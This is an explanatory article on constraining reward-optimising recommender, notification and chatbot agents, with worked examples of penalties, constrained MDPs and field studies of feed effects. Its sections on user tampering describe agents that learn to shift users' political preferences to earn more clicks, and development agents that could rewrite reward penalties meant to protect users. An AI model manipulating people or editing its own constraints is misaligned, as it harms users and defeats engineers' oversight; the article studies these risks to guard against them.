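# Safety constraints for reward-optimising agents that act on human users

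## What are these agents, and what does it mean to constrain them?

Many online services use software to decide what each person receives. It orders the videos in a feed, times notifications and health reminders, and writes a chatbot's replies. The software records how people respond and adjusts its later choices to raise a number, such as app opens, watch time or thumbs-up ratings. Researchers call that number the reward and the software an agent. A safety constraint limits what the agent may do to raise the reward. It might cap the messages each person gets in a day, or stop a redesign from reaching everyone if it makes too many people switch off notifications.

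### The loop from state to reward

LinkedIn's notification system has all the parts of the basic loop. When an event could trigger a message to a member, the agent receives a summary of the member's situation, called the state. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that the state includes the time of the last visit, the number of notifications over the past week and the count on the app's badge. The agent then either sends the message or doesn't. It collects a reward that rises with clicks and site visits and falls a little with every notification. The member's response also changes the next state, in which the last visit may be recent and the weekly count may be one higher.

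A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. The agent is trained to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

Mathematicians write this loop as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. This is a strong assumption when the state describes a person, because a few counters and timestamps don't record why somebody stopped opening an app.

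Reinforcement learning methods find a good policy by trial and error when the agent can't be given the transition probabilities in advance. The simplest is the bandit, named after the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, where pulling a lever doesn't change the machines. A contextual bandit also receives some information before each choice, so it can learn that one lever works better in the morning and another in the evening, but it still treats each choice as having no effect on the situation that follows. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes bandits as the most common choice in mobile health because they run reliably in studies where the team can't easily change the algorithm once it has started.

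Any such learner must explore, which means sometimes taking an action that it doesn't currently rate as best, or it will never find out whether its ratings are wrong. The crudest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action a small fraction of the time. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over how good each action is, draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw, so it tries actions whose value is uncertain fairly often and clearly bad ones rarely. On a live service, exploration means that some people get a message, or miss one, partly so that the system can learn. Prabhakar and colleagues thought continuous exploration on LinkedIn might carry "unbounded risks of deteriorating user experience", so they explored for only one week on a small percentage of members and trained the new policy from the logs.

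### Three more systems

YouTube's feed uses the same loop at a larger scale. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model that ranks the videos on the watch page. The state consists of the user and the candidate videos, the action is an ordering of those videos, and the reward comes from what the user does during the session. The company says it wants long-term satisfaction, which is slow to appear and hard to measure, so the reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

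The health prompt example is Oralytics, an app that encourages tooth-brushing among people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 participants who were in the trial for 70 days each. Twice a day, a contextual bandit decided whether to send each participant a prompt before their usual brushing time. Every Sunday, it updated a single model using everyone's data. Because a bandit is designed to optimise only immediate reward, the team used a reward that combined brushing quality with an approximation of how a prompt now would affect later states and rewards.

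The chatbot comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict whether a reply would earn a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to roughly one message in a thousand. They used those predictions as part of the reward for training the chatbot. Each action is a whole reply, so unlike LinkedIn's engineers, they could not list the options in advance.

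### Two optimisers

All four systems contain a serving policy, the rule that decides what each user receives. Since 2026, companies have also described development agents, AI systems built on large language models that rewrite or retune a serving policy and may test the result on live users. YouTube and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou each have one, and Kuaishou's engineers describe theirs in *AgentX* (2026).

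Wang and colleagues express the relation between the two as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

θ*(Φ) = the model weights θ that minimise the training loss under configuration Φ

Φ* = the configuration Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

The first line is the ordinary training of the ranking model. The second is the job that the development agent takes over from human engineers, which is to find the configuration whose trained model scores best on M, the business metrics that the company measures in live traffic. G stands for system-level limits, and the example given is training cost. So the words "subject to" in a formula like this protect users only if somebody puts limits into G that protect them.

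Φ includes the definition of the reward, so a development agent with access to all of Φ can change the reward that the serving policy optimises, including any penalty for harm that an engineer wrote into it. Each action of a serving policy delivers one notification or one page of videos to one person, whereas each action of a development agent gives a new policy to everybody in the test group. The development agent explores through A/B tests, which assign users at random to two or more versions and compare the results.

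*AutoLR* (2026), a study of another such system, makes the same distinction between language models that act as recommendation engineers and language models that serve recommendations directly. This distinction may become less clear with agents that keep intervening in a deployed recommender, measure the effects and adapt, because they are also in a feedback loop with users, though indirectly. *CORAL* (2026) builds one such agent and notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to them.

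### When the environment is a person

Reinforcement learning developed on games and robots, and some of its conventions come from that work. A chess program can lose a million games in training without harming anyone. A warehouse robot may damage a shelf, but the shelf has no interests. In LinkedIn's system, Prabhakar and colleagues write, "we allow the user to be part of the environment". In reinforcement learning theory, an agent acts on its environment to collect reward, so here it acts on a person, who can be annoyed, misled or helped.

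A person also changes in response to what the agent does. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the system's output has caused, and it can happen without any plan to cause it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a contextual bandit that assumes users' tastes are fixed, when in fact its recommendations change them. The bandit alters what it is trying to estimate, and its model doesn't represent that. A full MDP can represent the effect. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) treats the user and their history as the state, so the transition probabilities describe how a recommendation changes the user. Representing the effect doesn't make the agent avoid it, because an agent that can predict how its actions change people can also choose actions to produce those changes.

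*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also allows the reward function to change. Its "Dynamic Reward MDP" adds a parameter θ (unrelated to the model weights above) for what the person currently values. The reward depends on θ, and each action may change both θ and the state. An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function, so "the best policy" has a definite meaning. When θ can change, someone has to choose whether to judge a policy by what the person wanted before the agent acted or by what they want afterwards, and these standards can favour different policies.

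Users often don't know that there was a choice. When LinkedIn's agent decides against sending a time-sensitive notification, the system drops it, and the member can't complain about a message they never received. A feed shows only the chosen ordering, and a person in an A/B test normally sees only their own version. Oralytics is the exception among the four, since its participants went through a consent procedure for the study. In the other three, designers can't count on users to notice a bad policy and push back, except through the clicks, visits and opt-outs that the system already records.

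### Where a limit can sit

The bluntest constraint limits which actions an agent can take. Oralytics had two decision points a day and could send at most one prompt at each, so it could never send more than two a day, whatever it learned. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) describe a looser limit in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*. Their agents, which their employer sells, sent marketing messages to lapsed users of a delivery app and chose the content, timing and channel of each. For the last seven months of an eleven-month trial, the agents ran without human curation but could only combine components from a fixed library supplied by marketers. Such limits hold even if the agent learns something wrong, but someone has to identify the unwanted actions beforehand. They also can't directly cap outcomes such as opt-outs, because users decide whether to opt out.

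A limit can apply to outcomes if it is part of the learning objective, which consists of the quantity that training maximises and any conditions attached to it. LinkedIn's penalty for every notification is an example of a limit placed in the objective. Such a limit works only if the training data record the harm and the agent can predict it well enough.

The third place to put a constraint is the release process, where it limits which policies reach users and how many users they reach, regardless of what happened in training. LinkedIn ran its new policy against the old one in an A/B test before giving it to all members. In the deployment that *AutoLR* describes, the agent does everything from proposing ideas to packaging candidates, while engineers decide which candidates enter live tests and which go to full traffic. Unlike constraints in the first two places, release rules can bind a development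 agent as well as a serving policy, provided that the agent can't edit them. They also have a drawback that the others avoid, which is that a live test exposes some users to the candidate being tested.

An outside authority can impose limits that the developer has no power to waive. The ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the Oralytics protocol and consent procedures, and because the US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, the team had to register the design in advance, including the algorithm. Because of this requirement, the team wrote fallback rules beforehand to avoid improvised changes during the trial. For instance, if the system failed to build a schedule of prompts from the learned policy, it sent each prompt with probability one half. Commercial feeds and notification systems rarely face such strict requirements.

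### Hard constraints and soft penalties

Suppose R is a policy's expected reward and H is its expected harm, measured in some chosen unit. Under a hard constraint, the agent maximises R subject to H ≤ d, where d is a fixed limit, so a policy that exceeds the limit is ruled out however much reward it would earn. Under a soft penalty, the agent maximises R − λH, where λ is the amount deducted for each unit of harm, so it will accept more harm whenever the gain in reward is greater than the added deduction.

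Engineers use the word "guardrail" for both hard limits and soft penalties. Prabhakar and colleagues call their volume term a guardrail, but it is a soft penalty. Each notification subtracts a fixed amount from a weighted sum of visits and clicks, and the formula never forbids sending another. In their live test, the penalty worked well with one learning method and badly with another. The method they adopted deliberately lowers its estimates for actions that the logs cover poorly, and it cut notification volume by 1.73% while site visits rose by 0.24%. The same kind of network without that correction sent 7.72% more notifications than the old system, and weekly active users fell by 0.69%. How well a soft penalty works therefore depends on how accurately the agent estimates the reward from the penalised action.

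Han and colleagues measured this trade-off in Meta's chatbot. They kept the reward weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and raised the weight on predicted Love reactions from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.3. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, and safety scores fell at both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a notification agent can adopt a quiet policy or a busy one. The quiet policy yields 1.0 extra app opens per user per week, and 0.2% of users switch notifications off each week. The busy policy yields 1.6 extra opens and 0.8% opt-outs. In the table, the penalty rate λ is in extra opens per percentage point of weekly opt-outs.

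| Policy (invented numbers) | Extra opens per user-week | Weekly opt-outs | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Busy | 1.6 | 0.8% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

With no penalty, the agent picks the busy policy. The policies tie at λ = 1, and the quiet one wins at any higher λ. At λ = 2 its lead looks safe. But suppose a development agent then finds better wording that raises the busy policy from 1.6 to 2.4 extra opens, with opt-outs unchanged. The busy policy now scores 0.8 and beats the quiet one again, although it drives away as many people as before. A hard limit of 0.5% weekly opt-outs would reject the busy policy however many extra opens it gained.

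Users who opt out stop producing opens, which gives a patient agent a reason to prefer the quiet policy even without a limit. With the original numbers, however, it would have to be very patient. The busy policy stays ahead on total opens for about three and a half years, by which time it has lost more than three quarters of its users, compared with about three in ten under the quiet policy. This assumes that both rates stay constant, nobody returns, and only the remaining users produce extra opens.

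## Why would an agent rewarded for users' responses harm them?

None of the agents described so far is directly rewarded for upsetting people or changing their politics, but an agent may still do these things if they raise its reward. It can come to harm people in three ways. Its reward may be a poor proxy for what people want, so it gives them what they respond to instead. It may have to try bad options on real people to learn that they are bad. And if its reward covers a long enough period, it may earn more by changing people than by serving them as they are.

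### Responses that people don't endorse

A click doesn't show whether the user was glad of it afterwards. A model that ranks posts by predicted clicks will put an infuriating post above an interesting one if it predicts more clicks for the infuriating one. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

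*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 regular users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the posts from both lists in shuffled order.

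Differences are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings varied within the chronological list. Posts from the algorithm's list expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24 SD). They left readers angrier (0.27 SD) and with a lower opinion of those opponents (0.17 SD). Asked whether they wanted to see such posts, participants rated the algorithm's list slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but its political posts lower (0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the algorithmic feed. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted from the feed as a whole, and it was misleading about the political posts they wanted.

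Ranking by survey answers wouldn't fully solve this. Survey answers are also a proxy, and they can favour content that flatters the reader. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty posts for each person by that person's stated preference. Anger and hostility fell, but the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The result might differ with more posts to choose from, since the algorithm had already picked about half of these for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit covers only one moment in each person's use of Twitter.

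### Learning at users' expense

Even with a perfect reward, an agent would still need to explore. Suppose a notification service makes a million decisions a day and picks a random option in 2% of them (the numbers are invented). If one option in ten is a message that distresses people, the service sends it 2,000 times a day through exploration alone. Plain ε-greedy exploration continues at that rate even after the agent has rated the message as its worst option. Thompson sampling would send it less and less often, but only if the distress lowers the reward. If people open the message and feel bad afterwards, the agent may learn to send it more.

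How long exploration lasts depends on how clearly people react. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* analyses a simple method that picks one of two contrasting items at random, shows it repeatedly, and then keeps it or switches to the other, depending on the user's reactions. Exploration takes σ² log(T) / a² recommendations, where T is the total number of recommendations, σ measures the noise in the reactions, and a is small when the user's feelings about either item are weak or the items don't contrast much. With σ = 1, T = 1,000 and a = 0.5, exploration lasts about 28 recommendations. If a falls to 0.25, it lasts about 110. Exploration therefore lasts longest for people with weak preferences, and half of all users start with the item they like less.

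In this model, each of those recommendations also changes the user's tastes, so even an agent that explores only to learn can shift their preferences.

### When a worse recommendation earns more

An agent that plans ahead can also gain from such a shift. In an invented example, the agent makes two recommendations and earns a reward of 1 for each click. A reader clicks on a calm article with probability 0.40 and on a provocative article with probability 0.30. After seeing one provocative article, however, the reader clicks on the next provocative one with probability 0.60.

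| First article | Second article | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 |
| Calm | Provocative | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Provocative | Calm | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 |
| Provocative | Provocative | 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 |

An agent that maximises only the next click shows two calm articles. An agent that maximises total clicks shows a provocative article first, even though it earns less at that step, because seeing it makes the reader more likely to click at the second step. With a discount factor γ, two provocative articles earn 0.30 + 0.60γ and two calm ones earn 0.40 + 0.40γ, so the provocative pair earns more whenever γ is above 0.5.

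Longer horizons make much smaller shifts worthwhile. Over thirty recommendations, the agent gives up 0.10 clicks at the first step and has twenty-nine later steps to recover them. It comes out ahead if the provocative article raises the click probability from 0.40 to 0.404 at every later step.

An agent with a long horizon also has some reason not to drive users away, as in the earlier notification example, but it may still change the tastes of those who stay.

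### The user-tampering simulation

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) named this problem and tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper with users without any hint. The agent can't see a user's opinions or interests. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The agent's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Because these hidden interests affect future clicks, and recommendations can change them, an agent can raise its reward by influencing users' opinions even though those opinions aren't in its data.

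Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish the possibility of tampering from its occurrence. Tampering is learnable if the agent can raise its expected reward by influencing users' opinions. A policy exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from that of a policy trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

In one simulation, an agent makes thirty recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for every click. It can see only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked on. The training population has five users.

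| Simulated user | Clicks on left-wing article | Clicks on centrist article | Clicks on right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Tampering is possible because whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 0.75. The reverse happens for right-wing users, while a centrist user's click probabilities never change.

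The agent learned through Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimates as rewards arrive. Every training episode began with a user drawn at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simpler version of Q-learning than the neural-network version in large recommenders, because only the simpler one is proven to converge on the best policy. They wanted to be sure that the agent would discover tampering if it earned more reward.

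Over 10,000 test episodes with each user, the policy for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter, the agent showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles and learned from the responses what kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. For the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than at the start. With right-wing users, the agent followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist, whom it couldn't influence, articles that matched their existing tastes. The three phases appeared again with four users outside the five it was trained on, two of them more extreme than any of those five, so the agent had learned a general method.

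Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude baseline, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stayed with whichever source had earned the most per recommendation. Its total reward was similar to the trained agent's. Tampering therefore gained the agent little reward, yet the agent learned to do it in repeated training runs. In this setting, a constraint against tampering might reduce reward very little, but training won't find the harmless policy on its own just because that policy earns almost as much. However, ten random choices among three sources include about three opposing articles on average, so the baseline accidentally polarised its users a little, and some of its reward may have come from that.

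### Short-sighted agents and the loop around them

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that making the agent short-sighted can fail as a remedy, even though an agent with γ = 0 has no reason to sacrifice a click now for easier clicks later. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news recommender can cause it by changing what its readers like, or by driving some of them away so that those who remain are easier to predict. The shift may be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. It becomes a problem when a recommender improves its score by changing its readers instead of predicting them better.

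An incentive can exist without affecting what a learner does, for instance because the learner never observes the delayed payoff. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they built small "unit tests" to find out what makes a learner act on it. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent averages 0 per step if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it never does, but an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 should count only the immediate loss and refuse.

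Ordinary short-sighted learners did refuse to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, although the reward formula had not changed. Those that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them. Even without an outer loop, one short-sighted method, Q-learning with some random exploration, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

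The same thing happened, less starkly, in a toy news service. There, seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users return more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, so a test on a weak model could have missed it. Moving learners between copies of the environment was meant to stop any of them benefiting from changes it had made. This method worked in the unit tests but failed in the news service.

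These results matter for development agents, which also form an outer loop. Such an agent compares serving policies by their scores over a whole live test. If one version happens to make users more habitual or easier to predict, it will score better and the agent will keep it, even if every version maximises only the next response. This is an extrapolation, because Krueger and colleagues didn't study language-model agents, but the mechanism requires only that something selects policies by results that build up over time.

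### Tastes that follow the feed

*Preference Dynamics* shows more exactly how a reward can hide a shift. It represents a user's tastes as an arrow p of length 1 and each item as another such arrow, q. The user's liking for the item is the inner product pᵀq, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. After the user sees the item, their tastes become

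p + η(pᵀq)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets how impressionable the user is. People move towards things they like and away from things they dislike, and stronger feelings move them further.

Suppose a user's liking for some item is 0.5, and η = 0.5. After one showing, the liking is 0.65, and after five it is 0.97. The agent has repeated one mediocre choice until the person liked it, without finding anything better for them. Maximising ratings is then almost trivial, because any item the user likes even slightly will do, and the total reward lost compared with perfect recommendations never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the service runs. We therefore can't tell from high ratings whether an agent discovered a person's tastes or produced them. If there are fewer items than users, people who started with different tastes also end up clustered around the same few items.

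The paper then changes the agent's goal to keeping the user's tastes where they started. Always showing the available item closest to those tastes fails, because the user still drifts towards it. A random mixture of items can hold tastes roughly in place if the catalogue is varied enough and the agent knows the user's original tastes.

### Do real feeds change people?

All of these models assume that recommendations change users, so they can't be evidence that real recommendations do. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in their news service occurs "by construction", and Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, but said the aim was not to prove that manipulation is happening now.

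The models also make different assumptions about how people react. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a left-wing reader who sees a right-wing article comes to want more left-wing articles, whereas in Krueger and colleagues' news service, seeing the article makes the reader more interested in its topic. Both rules have some basis in research, the first in work on exposure to opposing views and the second in work on how repetition makes claims seem truer. But an agent that learned to exploit one rule would do badly if people followed the other. The simulations show only that if recommendations shift people in a way that raises later reward, ordinary learning methods can find and use the shift.

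The largest field experiment covered here on whether feeds change people found no detectable effect on their attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed one group less content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such content made up 36.2% of what this group saw, against 53.7% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. The study was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Another experiment from the same election replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook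 and Instagram with chronological ones and, according to Milli and colleagues, also found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days, so that they saw more or fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The change in exposure altered affective polarisation, and seeing such posts made people sadder and angrier immediately. These results may differ from those of Nyhan and colleagues because this experiment selected posts by their content, while the earlier one changed whose posts people saw. The platform and the year were also different.

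The newest of these experiments suggests another reason for the earlier null results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

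| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5% level, and none in the last column is. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification or affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

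Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, users began following conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Removing an algorithm therefore doesn't show how it affected people when they were first exposed to it, so the null results from Facebook and Instagram are weaker evidence of harmlessness. Withdrawing a bad serving policy also doesn't necessarily reverse its effects on users.

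The X result calls for caution. The effect of switching the algorithmic feed on comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed even though the algorithmic one was the default, and they may not react as other users do. The effect is also small, about the size of the smallest effect the Facebook study could exclude, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to, even allowing for the different attitudes they measured.

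These experiments answer part of the objection to the simulations by showing that a real ranking algorithm can change some political attitudes within weeks, and that some of the change can persist after the algorithm is switched off. They don't show that any agent learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. X's algorithm may have moved opinions as a side effect of predicting engagement one post at a time, which would be a preference shift but not user tampering. Engagement rose by 0.14 SD when the algorithm was switched on, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better-matched posts from the effect of changes in users. To detect tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, researchers would have to compare the deployed policy with one trained on people whose preferences don't respond to recommendations, and such people exist only in simulations.

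## How is a limit written into the learning algorithm?

Engineers can guard against some of these harms during training by giving every step a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 if the user switches notifications off and 0 if they don't. The agent has to keep the total cost under a limit while it raises the reward. Researchers call an MDP with costs and limits a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.

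### A limit and its price

In a CMDP, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Most learning methods can only maximise a single number. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way around this, which is to fold the limit into the reward with a multiplier λ:

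L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Mathematicians call L the Lagrangian. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, and then the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit, and it falls, though never below zero, while the policy stays within it.

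For any fixed λ, this is equivalent to the soft penalty R − λH, because λd is the same for every policy. But engineers now choose the limit d, and the algorithm adjusts λ until the harm matches it, whereas with a soft penalty they choose λ and get whatever harm results. *LWGR* (2026) uses this update to train a recommender built on a generative model, with a limit on how far the new model may fall behind a reference model. That limit protects the quality of the recommendations, and the update removes the need to tune a penalty weight by hand.

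The invented notification agent shows how the update behaves. Its quiet policy produces 1.0 extra opens per user per week, and 0.2% of users opt out each week. Its busy policy produces 1.6 extra opens, and 0.8% opt out. Suppose the company caps weekly opt-outs at 0.5%, sets η to 1, starts λ at 0 and updates λ every week.

| Week | λ | Policy with the higher score | Opt-outs minus cap (percentage points) | New λ |
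|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Busy | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Busy | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Busy | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Busy | +0.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Quiet | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | Busy | +0.3 | 1.2 |

From then on the agent alternates between the two policies. It uses the busy one half the time and averages 1.3 extra opens, the most any mixture can achieve under the limit. Opt-outs exceed the limit in the first weeks and the agent never makes up for the excess, so they average about 0.52% over the first year. The excess doesn't grow, however, so the average gets closer to 0.5% the longer the system runs.

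The multiplier settles around 1, which means that loosening the limit gains extra opens at a rate of one for each percentage point of opt-outs. If the company raised the cap from 0.5% to 0.6%, the agent could use the busy policy two-thirds of the time and earn 1.4 opens, a gain of 0.1. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the constraint loosens. A multiplier of zero means that loosening the limit slightly wouldn't improve the result.

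The multiplier adjusts when the agent finds a better way to earn reward. In the earlier example, better wording raised the busy policy to 2.4 opens, and a fixed penalty of λ = 2 no longer stopped the agent from choosing it. With a cap, the multiplier would rise to about 2.3. The agent would still use the busy policy only half the time, and opt-outs would stay at 0.5%.

### Why the right price isn't enough

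No fixed multiplier produces the half-and-half mixture. The agent always prefers the busy policy when the multiplier is below 1 and the quiet one when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two policies score the same, so the agent has no reason to choose an even split.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with the right multiplier, the maximum of L equals the highest reward possible within the limits, provided that some policy meets every limit with some margin. In the example, L is 1.3 for both policies at λ = 1, which is also what the best mixture earns. But an agent that maximises L with that multiplier may still use the busy policy every week.

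*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a task that no penalty can specify. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of rewards for being in each place can ensure that an agent learns to do this.

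Updating the multiplier helps only while the updates continue. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the sequence of actions meets the limits in the long run and that its reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to η. They don't prove this for the policy at any single moment, and their counterexamples rule out a general proof. If a team trained the notification agent, stopped when λ was 0.9 and shipped the result, every user would get the busy policy. The paper's remedy is to make λ an input to the policy and keep updating it after deployment, so the system must keep measuring the cost for as long as it serves users.

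### Who bears the average

Even when the agent meets the cap on average, opt-outs exceed it in half of the weeks. The opt-out rate is 0.8% in busy weeks, and lower rates in quiet weeks bring the average down to 0.5%. The system could instead give half of its users the busy policy permanently and the other half the quiet one. The average in the first week would still be 0.5%, but if the rates stayed constant, about 34% of the busy half would opt out within a year, compared with about 10% of the quiet half.

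A limit on expected cost allows either arrangement. It also allows a policy to offset rare disasters with many harmless runs, as *SteinGate* (2026) points out. Two surveys, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describe several stricter limits. In the table, C is the total cost over some period, and the examples are invented.

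| Limit | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average C ≤ d | Weekly opt-outs average at most 0.5% |
| Expected cost per group | average C ≤ d within each group | The same cap applies separately to new users and to teenagers |
| Probability of a high cost | P(C > k) ≤ ε | At most 1% of users get more than 20 messages a month |
| Average of the worst cases | mean of the highest 5% of C ≤ d | The 5% of users who get the most messages average at most 25 |
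| Every run | P(C ≤ k) = 1 | No user ever gets more than 30 messages a month |
| Every step | each action must pass a check | No message goes out at night |

The last two suit quantities the system controls, such as the number of messages. Users decide whether to opt out, so a per-user limit on opt-outs has to cap a predicted probability. It protects a user only to the extent that the prediction is accurate for that user.

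Limits on the worst cases also need more data. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the noise in learning from these cases can grow in inverse proportion to the share of cases counted as worst, so moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% could make the learning signal five times as noisy.

Engineers can sometimes limit the probability of an unsafe event by limiting an average cost, if they choose the cost carefully. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with walking and flying robots, uses this method to keep the chance of ever entering an unsafe state below δ. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/n to each unsafe step and −δ/n to each safe one, where n is the number of steps. With no discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so if the average total is at or below zero, the average number of unsafe steps per run is at most δ. The chance of at least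 one unsafe step can't exceed that average, so it is also at most δ. If a notification service counted any day with more than ten messages as unsafe, it could use this method to keep the share of users who had such a day in a given month under 1%. The rule is stricter than necessary when unsafe days come in clusters, because it counts each of them.

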